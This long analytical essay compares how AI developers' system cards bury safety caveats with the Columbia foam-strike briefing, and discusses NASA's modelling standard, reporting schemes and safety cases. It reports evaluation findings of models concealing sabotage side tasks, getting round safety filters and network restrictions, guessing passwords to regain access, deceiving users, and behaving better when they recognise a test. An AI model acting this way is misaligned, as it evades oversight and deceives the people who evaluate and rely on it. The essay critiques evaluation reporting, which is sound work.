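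The researchers thought the safety results were the clearest case of Anthropic presenting its model too favourably, because it reported some declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying the user, so a customer can't be sure they are using the model that was scored. Similarly, three of the scores for Fable models in OpenAI's table come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote.

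Nine of the 40 rows in the Astra tables are OpenAI's own internal tests. One of them measures how often a model makes false claims about its abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's published rate changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then back to 4.2. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model. The launch post left out details of the test, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about it either, not even the number of questions.

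Forlini also noticed that the press draft of the post had given Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6 is the score with OpenAI's tools at maximum effort, and 99.9 is the score at the second-highest effort level. OpenAI says in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it probably just replaced the lower score with the higher one. The GPT-5.6 card was more informative because it showed how performance changed across effort levels instead of giving a single score.

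A test of hacking skill shows how much such a choice can matter. OpenAI built it from 20 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, and Astra scored 39 percent. OpenAI raised Sol's score from 5.5 to 11.5 percent in the first day, then told Forlini that it might change it back because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The table in the post now lists 5.5, with a footnote that calls that figure "an artifact" of a limit on the number of turns and gives 11.5 for a run that hit fewer limits. Astra's score is therefore either seven times Sol's or a little over three times, and OpenAI has given a reason to distrust each of Sol's figures.

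Reuel and Hardy also contributed to a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same thing, the outside testers had provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. Some of the settings may be missing only from the databases the survey drew on, and present in the original reports.

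For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations on the rest, and for about half of those, the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold.

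## Are uncertain safety findings softened in system cards?

Leaving a condition out of a safety judgement is more like the Columbia case than leaving the harness out of a benchmark score, because it makes a danger look smaller. Safety judgements are also harder to check than scores, because ruling out a danger depends partly on test results and partly on how the developer's staff interpret them.

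The system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 contain versions of all four faults of the Boeing slide: the mismatched title, the late caveat, the vague words and the explained-away result. These faults are easiest to find in Anthropic's cards because it publishes its reasoning at length, and shorter cards give critics less to quote.

### Sixteen members of staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety rules included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic relied on sets of programming and research tasks to rule this out. A model that failed them could not be near the threshold, but passing them left the question open, because doing well on short tasks doesn't prove that a model can do a whole job.

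Anthropic reported in the card that Opus 4.6 had passed most of these tests. In one, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental harness and 190-fold with the standard one. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.6124, just over the 0.6 at which Anthropic's method calls for closer scrutiny. The tests were now saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to separate safe from dangerous ability, and Anthropic wrote that they were no use for ruling out dangerous ability.

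So Anthropic fell back mainly on a survey, asking 16 of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model less capable. It recorded the result as 0 of 16.

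A reader would have met these facts in the following order.

| Page of the card | What Anthropic wrote there |
| --- | --- |
| 3 (abstract) | Nothing about the threshold or the survey |
| 13 | The rule-out is "primarily informed by qualitative impressions" and a staff survey |
| 14 | None of the 16 believed the model could do the job, though some thought it might be close with powerful enough tools |
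| 185 | "0 of 16", and a rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" |
| 186–187 | Five of the 16 had first answered differently |

The caveat is missing from the abstract, stated clearly on page 13 and most candidly on page 185. Anthropic deserves credit for including it as early as page 13 in a card of more than 200 pages. But the 11–3–2 split, which a sceptic would want to see first, is the last of these details to appear.

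METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made more details of the survey public. The risk report relied on the same 16 people, and Anthropic let METR see the questions. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45 percent, the result would still have been 0 of 16. Anthropic also titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards the expected answer.

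One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly changed their answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but METR thought it inaccurate to write that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested reporting that one person had not directly answered the question and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent. It expected Anthropic to correct this in the risk report.

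Anthropic went back to the five respondents but not to the eleven who had answered "unlikely", who could also have misread the question. The Boeing team had likewise looked hardest for reasons to doubt the alarming result. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five and found no sign of strong pressure on them, so the corrected answers may all be sincere. They are still weaker evidence than the first answers, because the respondents now knew which answer needed explaining.

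METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this" and relied instead on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field. Neither Anthropic's report nor the Columbia slides contained enough evidence to show whether their conclusions were right, though Anthropic's probably was and the Columbia engineers' was not.

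Anthropic's best defence is that the rule-out hardly mattered. Crossing the threshold would have required a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already met, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was unsure, so it wrote that case anyway and published it on 10 February. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but was worried by the method. He wrote that "the system for that has broken down", referring to the company's procedure for making such judgements, and added that every other developer's was worse.

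The same card contains a plainer mismatch. In the introduction, on page 9, Anthropic writes that "None of the issues we identified rise to concerning levels". On page 93 it reports that Opus 4.6 is much better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work without attracting attention, when testers tell it to, and writes "We find this concerning". Anthropic adds that the finding doesn't undermine its other conclusions, and the abstract does mention the increase, but the introduction leaves out the judgment that it is concerning.

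Anthropic also disclosed, on page 15, that it had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. A model with bad intentions could have tampered with its own results. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. That finding presumably relied in part on tests run on the same kind of software, so the reassurance is partly circular. The caveat is easy to find in the card, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

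### Summary and body in the Claude Opus 5 card

By July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its system cards opened with an executive summary of about three pages. The Opus 5 summary is informative, but several of its statements leave out a qualifier that appears in the body of the card.

| Subject | Executive summary | Body of the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk from misaligned behaviour | "very low" | "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview" |
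| What monitoring found | "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion" | No sandbagging, no "overtly malicious actions", no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion" |
| Replacing research staff | "not close" | Not close, "especially relatively senior ones" |
| Research tests once used for rule-outs | Not mentioned | They no longer show that the model falls short |
| Model noticing that it is being tested | Not mentioned | "elevated levels" |

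(*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test.)

Most of these are small. The row on monitoring is less serious than it looks, because Anthropic reports in the preceding sentences that the model had occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A reader can therefore guess that "oversight evasion" means something worse. The summary's "attempting to access a service illegitimately" is vaguer than the body, where Anthropic explains that an early version of the model, logged out by accident, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

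The phrase about senior staff matters more, because Anthropic had changed the threshold since February. The old threshold concerned the work of one entry-level researcher. A model crosses the new one if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up the company's progress. In February Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the old threshold. In July it wrote in the summary that Opus 5 did not cross "the automated AI R&D capability threshold", and a reader who remembered February could easily assume that this was the old threshold.

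There are fair reasons to change a threshold, and the July card sets out the new definition in full on page 28. But the new definition changes what is being ruled out, and the conclusion can still sound like one about the old threshold, much as the title about Crater's behaviour in old tests sounded like a statement about *Columbia*. If Opus 5 is not close to replacing research staff, "especially relatively senior ones", it is presumably a bit closer to replacing junior ones. Anthropic's conclusion leaves open whether the model could do the job the February threshold described.

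The rule-out also rested more on private evidence than before. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the old research tests, so Anthropic stopped relying on them. It now gave the most weight to its staff's experience of using the model every day, followed by internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic publishes those measures only in part, for competitive reasons. Both facts are easy to find in the body but missing from the summary.

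### Three runs of an experiment

The July card's chapter on biology has the best example of a developer explaining away an adverse result. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 didn't cross this threshold, and in the summary it judged that the model posed no more risk in this field than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model.

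On the automated tests, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic didn't run trials with human participants or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5.

The evidence that Opus 5 was weaker, despite the test scores, came from a small experiment. The researchers gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project that would end in 30 protein designs. Mythos 5 did this once and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. It produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt, and in the other it produced nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributed this to Opus 5 getting stuck checking its own work.

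There were three runs in all, and the version of Opus 5 tested wasn't the one Anthropic released. Anthropic says it hasn't done these experiments at scale. A skilled user might also get around a tendency to get stuck by telling the model to move on, though this is a guess. The caveat does appear, but far down in the document, on pages 26 and 27.

Still, Anthropic did more here than the Boeing team, which never tested its reasons for discounting Crater. Anthropic had an explanation for why the test scores overstated the model's ability, and it ran a check that could have disproved that explanation. A few more runs with the final version would have made the result good evidence.

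### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic's rating for the risk that a misaligned model causes serious harm is a word, and the word has moved about during 2026.

| Date | Document | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Card for Claude Opus 4.6 | "remains low" |
| 10 February | Sabotage Risk Report for the same model | "Very low but not negligible" |
| 30 June | Card for Claude Sonnet 5, summary | "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
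| 24 July | Card for Claude Opus 5, summary | "very low" |
| 24 July | Card for Claude Opus 5, body | "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview" |
| September | Card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | "low" |

The first two rows describe one model a few days apart, and the question is worded slightly differently in each. The fifth row is odd compared with the first. Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview, so by July its risk must have been below "very low", although Anthropic had called it "low" in the model's own card. A reader who compared only the words would conclude that the risk had fallen between February and July, although Anthropic believed it had risen.

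"Very low" has the same weakness as "significantly" on the Boeing slide, because a risk can rise by an amount the developer thinks worth recording and still be called "very low". The starting level is also unstated. For a catastrophe that could kill many people, some readers would take "very low" to mean one chance in a million and others one in a hundred, and these call for very different safeguards.

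Anthropic avoided this in June, when the Sonnet 5 summary gave the rating and the direction of change in one short sentence. Less than a month later, the Opus 5 summary gave only the rating, and the comparison appeared on pages 32 and 34. There is no obvious motive for the omission, since the body of the card is frank and the September card attributes the next rise to the incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. More likely, different people wrote the two summaries and nobody had decided that the comparison must always be included.

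Ratings also carry over from one card to the next. In its July summary for Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that it had rated Claude Fable 5 "very low", that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows nothing newly worrying, and that the risk from Opus 5 is therefore also "very low". The Fable 5 rating built on an April risk assessment for Mythos Preview. Each step is reasonable, but an error in the April assessment would affect every later model's rating, and a reader of the Opus 5 summary would have to open two more documents to look for it.

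### When the model knows that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine good results across a whole card. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its results hold for situations that look like tests but are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, where nobody seems to be checking. Like Crater, the tests have a validated range, and ordinary work may fall outside it.

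Developers can check in several ways whether a model suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic used at least three on Opus 4.6. The simplest is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Opus 4.6 did this about as often as the model before it, with a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, mainly on whether it complied with harmful requests. Because a model can suspect a test without writing so, Anthropic also tried to estimate this unwritten awareness.

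In the third, more direct method, researchers identify the patterns of activity inside the model that accompany its recognising a test, dampen them, and run the tests again. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, that is some reassurance, although the researchers may have missed other patterns with the same effect, or damaged the model in ways that make the comparison unfair. Anthropic repeated its automated audit and its tests for deception and flattery in this way.

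For Opus 5 it relied mainly on realism, building its audits from real sessions and real Anthropic code. It chose moments when a model would have had a good chance to undermine the company. A model has less reason to suspect a test if everything it sees is real.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness had probably not spoiled its findings for either model, and the cards give its grounds, but neither summary contains the caveat. In the abstract for Opus 4.6, Anthropic only lists evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigated. The finding itself is the eighth of 16 points on pages 92 to 94. In the summary for Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", but it doesn't report until page 33 that the model showed "elevated levels of evaluation awareness", though lower than some other recent models.

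This omission seems to me the most serious in the Opus 5 summary, because evaluation awareness would also produce a high audit score.

 

*Columbia*'s engineers at least had the two foam volumes on the same slide as their title.

An outside review of the May card, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, makes a similar complaint. It argues that in places "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence it can actually give", though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The reviewer doubts that some of the behavioural measures capture what Anthropic wants to know, citing evaluation awareness and the use of very similar models as judges. For one set of coding tests, for example, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 grade Opus 4.6. A judge with much the same training may overlook the same faults. The reviewer also thinks Anthropic paid too little attention to a decline in how well the model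 resists attacks while operating a computer.

OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which weakens the simplest check for evaluation awareness.

### The GPT-5 chart

A mistake in presenting a safety result can also make the result look worse. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of how often its models deceived users. For coding tasks, the labels gave GPT-5 a rate of 50.0 percent and o3, an older model, 47.4 percent, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the error a "mega chart screwup". OpenAI's written launch post gave the correct GPT-5 figure, 16.5 percent, and its system card also reported a large fall in deception from o3.

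The bars gave viewers the right idea, but the numbers made the new model look slightly more deceptive than the old one. This was carelessness, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything. The more useful fact is that GPT-5 still deceived in about one in six of these tests. This was available in writing from the first day, but the jokes about the chart overshadowed it.

### A study of eight documents

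Single cases can't show how common softening is. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, looked for patterns across eight release documents: three OpenAI cards (GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1), two Anthropic cards (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4), two Google documents on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. Samadi read each document closely to see whether an outsider could follow the steps from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard, and finally to the decision to release.

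Samadi argues that developers tend to reduce their results to a rating or scorecard, tie it to their own policy, support it with selected tables and short caveats, and then present the release as acceptable. In the GPT-4o card, for example, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium" because its highest category score was medium, for persuasion. Samadi worries that readers remember such a label and forget how the tests worked.

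In the short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google stated that the model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, but it put the definitions and most of the reasons in a separate report. Samadi doesn't object to this if readers can get from one document to the other, but considers it a weakness when the model card circulates alone. McCormack's oral summary, given without the engineers' charts, had the same weakness.

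Samadi worked alone and relied on judgement, and the article has no counts. It doesn't establish how many caveats reach a summary or whether readers form false beliefs. The sample also predates the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cards. The Simula researchers used a similar method to compare Anthropic's cards with one another and took a harsher view of the safety results.

### Bad news at the front

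Some cards put bad news first. As Samadi describes it, OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 opens with the model's safety problems, and OpenAI admits early on that its protections are limited and in some cases brittle. Its GPT-5.6 card also starts with the warning about the model going beyond what users intended.

Uncertainty has also changed a decision. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, although it had not established this. Unlike NASA, Anthropic required evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger, and it made its doubt prominent in the card.

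The Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 is a mixed case. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary from the day of release, reports that Anthropic used the executive summary to flag what it called the "most concerning" trend in the model's training. However, this warning came after the summary's opening conclusion that Opus 4.8 was no advance on the company's most capable model.

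The opening summaries of Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 report problems with the model more readily than problems with the tests. The Opus 4.6 abstract mentions that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and was too ready to act without permission. The Opus 5 summary mentions attempts to get round restrictions and "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Neither mentions that the research tests had saturated, that a rule-out rested largely on staff impressions, or that the model often suspected it was being tested.

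This can happen innocently, because authors see a model's misbehavior as a finding, which belongs in the summary, and a test's limits as part of the method, which belongs in the body. The Boeing engineers may have thought the same way about their last two lines, which were also about a test.

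## How can a report keep a caveat attached to its claim?

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires analysts who use a model outside its validated range to attach a warning to the result, stating how far outside the range they went and how that might affect the result. NASA issued the first edition in 2008 because of the Columbia accident.

NASA's administrator had asked the Diaz Team to identify which of the accident board's findings applied to the whole agency. In January 2004 the team called for a standard on how NASA develops, documents and uses its models. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, uses Crater as its example of what had gone wrong. NASA had looked for existing guidance to borrow and found plenty on building models but very little on using them. The problem with Crater was how it was used, since Boeing ran it far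 outside its validated range.

### What an analyst must report

NASA models everything from airflow to radiation, so one standard could not specify how to test each model. The standard focused on what analysts must tell decision-makers. Twelve of its original 49 requirements required analysts only to record the work they had done or state clearly that they had done none.

The 2024 edition has 43 requirements. The table applies some of them to the Columbia briefing.

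| What the analyst must report | What that would have been for Crater |
| --- | --- |
| The uncertainty in the result, in numbers or words, or a clear statement that no estimate exists | No estimate existed for a piece of foam this size |
| Any use outside the validated range: which limit, how far beyond it, and the consequences | At least 400 times the tested volume, with unknown consequences |
| Any assumption of the model that does not hold, with at least a rough idea of the effect | Crater ignores the dense layer at the base of the tile, which probably makes the hole shallower by an unknown amount |
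| The analysts' training and experience | Formal training, and two previous uses |
| What any technical reviews found | The experienced analysts at Huntington Beach had not checked the result |

NASA calls the warning in the second row a "placard". The Boeing slide already had part of one, because its last two lines gave the limit and the two volumes, but it left out the consequences. To add them, an engineer would have had to write either that nobody knew whether Crater predicted too much or too little damage at this size, or that it probably predicted too much. The team believed it predicted too much, so a placard might have repeated the same mistake. But that belief would have been written beside the number, where a manager could have asked what evidence supported it.

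The option to state that no estimate exists suits a case like Columbia's. Blattnig and colleagues explain that NASA allowed this option partly because analysts may have little time during a flight.

NASA recommends, but does not require, that a report include dissenting technical opinions. Some engineers were uneasy about the judgment that foam would not break the RCC on the wing's front edge, and a report written under the current standard could still omit their concern.

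### Crater on the credibility scale

NASA also has analysts rate their work from 0 to 4 on 11 factors. Five concern how well engineers built and tested the model, and six concern the particular use. Level 0 means "insufficient evidence". To reach a level, the work has to meet all of that level's conditions.

For small debris, Crater might have reached level 2 for validation if the project had accepted its overstated damage predictions as agreement with the tests. Its ratings for use on *Columbia* would have been lower. These ratings are rough estimates based on the accident board's account.

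| Factor | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit between this use and the permitted uses | 0 or 1 | Level 2 requires staying within the model's limits |
| Quality of the inputs | 1 | Analysts had estimated the foam's size, speed and angle from film |
| Uncertainty | 1 | The team named the main sources but did not work out their effect on the depth |
| Sensitivity to the inputs | 1 or 2 | The team knew that small changes in energy mattered, and ran several scenarios |
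| Technical review | 0 or 1 | The people who knew Crater best took no part |

(The sixth factor, the management of the process, depends on Boeing's internal records.)

In the first row, Level 1 requires that the model's simplifications be acceptable for the proposed use. The team's better reason for discounting Crater's prediction was that the formula leaves out the dense layer. If that omission justified setting the prediction aside, the simplification was not acceptable and the level is 0. The briefing would then have had to report that Crater provided insufficient evidence about this strike, in either direction.

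NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds, and analysts report the gap between those thresholds and the levels they achieved. A manager can still accept an analysis that scores all zeros, but can't easily claim to have thought it was solid.

### Who follows the standard

In 2008, five of NASA's ten centres did not agree with adopting the standard. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010) lists their main objections: the scope was unclear, the paperwork was heavy, it should not include a scale, and guidance would be better than requirements. NASA issued the standard anyway but let each programme decide whether to adopt it. Programmes still decide for themselves, although NASA now "highly" recommends the standard for critical decisions.

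Zang, who had chaired the group that developed the standard, reported that the centres were quite willing to impose it on contractors but very reluctant to follow it in their own work.

Cost doesn't seem to explain the reluctance. Lockheed Martin, which already documented its modelling carefully, estimated that complying with the standard would add about 1 percent to the cost of that work. A later presentation by Zang, Barth and colleagues, in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, puts Lockheed's figure at a few percent. On Ares I-X, a test rocket, one engineer read the standard, rated the models and prepared a 20-slide briefing in about a day.

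The objections Zang and colleagues describe are more personal. Some engineers took the scale as a challenge to their competence. Resistance was strongest to rating people's qualifications, a factor that also strongly influenced decision-makers. (In the 2024 edition, analysts report their qualifications but don't rate them.) Contractors on the James Webb Space Telescope were reluctant to let NASA share their ratings, even though the exercise was only for training. Project managers liked the option to state that no uncertainty estimate existed, but many researchers wanted to remove it, and engineers were most reluctant to use it.

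This last reluctance is a problem for any rule of this kind, because even after NASA made it acceptable to admit not knowing something, people were still reluctant to do so.

These accounts are about fifteen years old and give examples but no count of projects. NASA (2026) has since published a new handbook on applying the standard, so the agency has not abandoned it. But none of this shows that a placard has ever changed a decision.

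### Reporting standards for AI tests

The closest counterpart for tests of dangerous AI abilities is STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in documents such as system cards. A developer that follows it explains what threat the test relates to, how the test works, how hard staff tried to get the model's best performance, how the model scored, and how people or other models score. The developer also explains how it reached its conclusion from the scores and what results would have changed it.

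The Debris Assessment Team would have struggled with that last item, because it would have reached the same view of the tile whether Crater predicted shallow or deep damage. The item would also have helped readers of the Claude Opus 5 card. Anthropic judged the model weaker than Mythos 5 in biology partly on three runs of a protein-design experiment. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how many designs Opus 5 had to deliver to count as equal, readers could have seen how close the judgment was.

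STREAM improves how a test is reported but can't improve the test itself. It also concentrates on benchmarks, but models have saturated these, so developers now base some of their rule-outs on staff opinion and small experiments. Reuel and colleagues classify STREAM as covering only part of what a reporting framework should, and tracking who follows it is outside its scope.

Evaluation Cards are designed around the observation that evaluators seldom fill in new forms, so software assembles a record for each score from existing databases of published results and benchmark descriptions. The record traces the score through up to five levels. GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, is its accuracy on the advanced-maths part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. This scheme would treat partial and binary scores on OSWorld 2.0 as different metrics,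 so a reader would be less likely to compare 20.6 percent with 72.6 percent.

The software also flags missing test settings, thin documentation, results from only one party, and large differences between published scores. In effect, these flags add some caveats that the developer left off. Readers can choose a view for researchers or one for policy staff.

The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for, and they found test settings missing almost everywhere. These gaps are large, but measuring them doesn't show that the cards help. The researchers refined the cards through interviews with 12 practitioners, which didn't test whether readers make better decisions with them.

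Evaluation Cards also leave out what developers decide before a test, such as a pass mark, because those decisions rarely appear in published documents. A staff survey has no benchmark, so its result of "0 of 16" would not get a card.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The author divides the overall claim into smaller claims that must all hold and sets out the evidence for each, so each condition becomes a step in the argument. Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and it extended them to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

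The overall claim for *Columbia* was that the shuttle could land safely despite the foam strike. A very small safety case would have looked like this:

| Claim that had to hold | Evidence the team had |
| --- | --- |
| The foam missed the RCC or did not break it | In one of fifteen paths it hit the RCC; a formula based on ice predicted a hole; the analysts judged that foam was less dangerous than ice |
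| Any gouge in the tile stopped at the dense layer | Engineering judgment, against Crater's prediction |
| The structure behind the gouge could take the heat | A heating calculation that assumed the second claim |

The overall claim fails if any row fails. The layout puts the RCC in the first row, where a manager could see how little evidence the team had about it. Even a perfect version of the Boeing slide would still have been about tile.

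Several researchers, including a group at the UK's AI Security Institute, have proposed safety cases for advanced AI. One kind of argument in a safety case would be a rule-out, which is the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Others would rest on the safeguards around the model or on its lack of any inclination to misbehave. Writing out these arguments separately would show which safety claims depend on the model not having noticed the test.

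Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that it missed the main dangers, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway. BAE Systems, the contractor, had left many hazards open or unclassified and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured by two decades of foam strikes that the shuttle survived.

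### Outside reviewers

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the best example so far of a published outside review that records a disagreement. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence Anthropic gave for it. A rating in a system card would not have conveyed that difference.

Such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, usually through contracts the public never sees. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice reaches only the first level, where reviewers rely heavily on what the company gives them. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

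They also recommend that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Under this rule, if Anthropic withdrew its April assessment of Mythos Preview, the later "very low" ratings based on it would lapse until someone redid them.

But a review is a separate document, so someone who reads only the card's summary won't see it. NASA requires analysts to include the findings of technical reviews in their reports to decision-makers. A developer could similarly quote the reviewer's main objection in the card's summary.

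### Two rewrites

None of these schemes settles how to word the claim. The Boeing slide could have been a paragraph:

> Nobody has tested Crater on foam larger than 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit *Columbia* was about 1,920 cubic inches. Crater predicts a hole deeper than the tile. It overstated the damage in the small tests, and the dense layer at the base of the tile may have stopped the foam, but nobody has checked whether either is true for a piece this large. Our view that the shuttle can land safely depends on that layer having held. Pictures of the wing would be the best way to find out more.

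The paragraph uses only what the team knew on 24 January and allows for the engineers' opinion that the tile held. It includes Crater's prediction, which the slide left out, and is short enough to fit on a typical Boeing slide. Hindsight did help with the order, because someone writing that week would not have known which sentence to put first. The paragraph also would not have warned anyone about the RCC, except by giving a reason to photograph the wing.

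The system-card example is the audit result in the summary for Claude Opus 5, whose decisive caveat, the model's evaluation awareness, came on page 33. One sentence can hold both, starting with Anthropic's own claim:

> Claude Opus 5 is our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit, unless it behaved well because it recognised the test, which we think is unlikely but cannot rule out.

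This adds 16 words and keeps Anthropic's judgment that awareness probably did not spoil the result. A reporter can still stop quoting at the comma, but that is more deliberate than not reading as far as page 33.

### When everything has a caveat

Every finding in a system card has conditions, and a summary that included them all would be as hard to use as the card. NASA's standard has a similar problem. It lists eight occasions for an explicit warning, including a breach of the model's limits and any error message from the software, and an analyst could comply with eight equally prominent warnings. NASA asks for an estimate of each one's impact, which an analyst could use to rank them, but it doesn't ask for a ranking.

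To decide which caveats belong in the summary, a report's author could test whether the summary alone leads a reader to the same decision as the full report. The author names a decision, gives the summary to someone who had no part in the work, and writes down what that person would do. Then the person reads the rest. If they change their mind, whatever changed it belongs in the summary, next to the claim it undermines. Caveats that change nobody's decision can stay in the body.

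If a summary keeps the caveats that could change its reader's decision, the Boeing slide would start with the 640-fold difference in volume, and the exact speed needed to break a tile's coating could go in an appendix. For Claude Opus 4.6, which caveats to keep depends on the decision. METR and the blogger thezvi both read the details of the staff survey and still thought the risk acceptable, so the five changed answers may not belong in a summary for someone deciding whether to use the model. But those answers might well change the decision of a regulator judging whether Anthropic's method would work for the next, stronger model.

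The choice of reader matters as much as the choice of decision, because a reader who already believes the conclusion could pass a bad summary. The managers at the Mission Evaluation Room briefing heard some of the engineers' doubts and, by the engineers' account, still focused on the answer. A second reading of a 200-page card takes days, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to use its own staff, who already know what is on page 33. The test also won't reveal what is missing from the whole report, such as the hole in the RCC.
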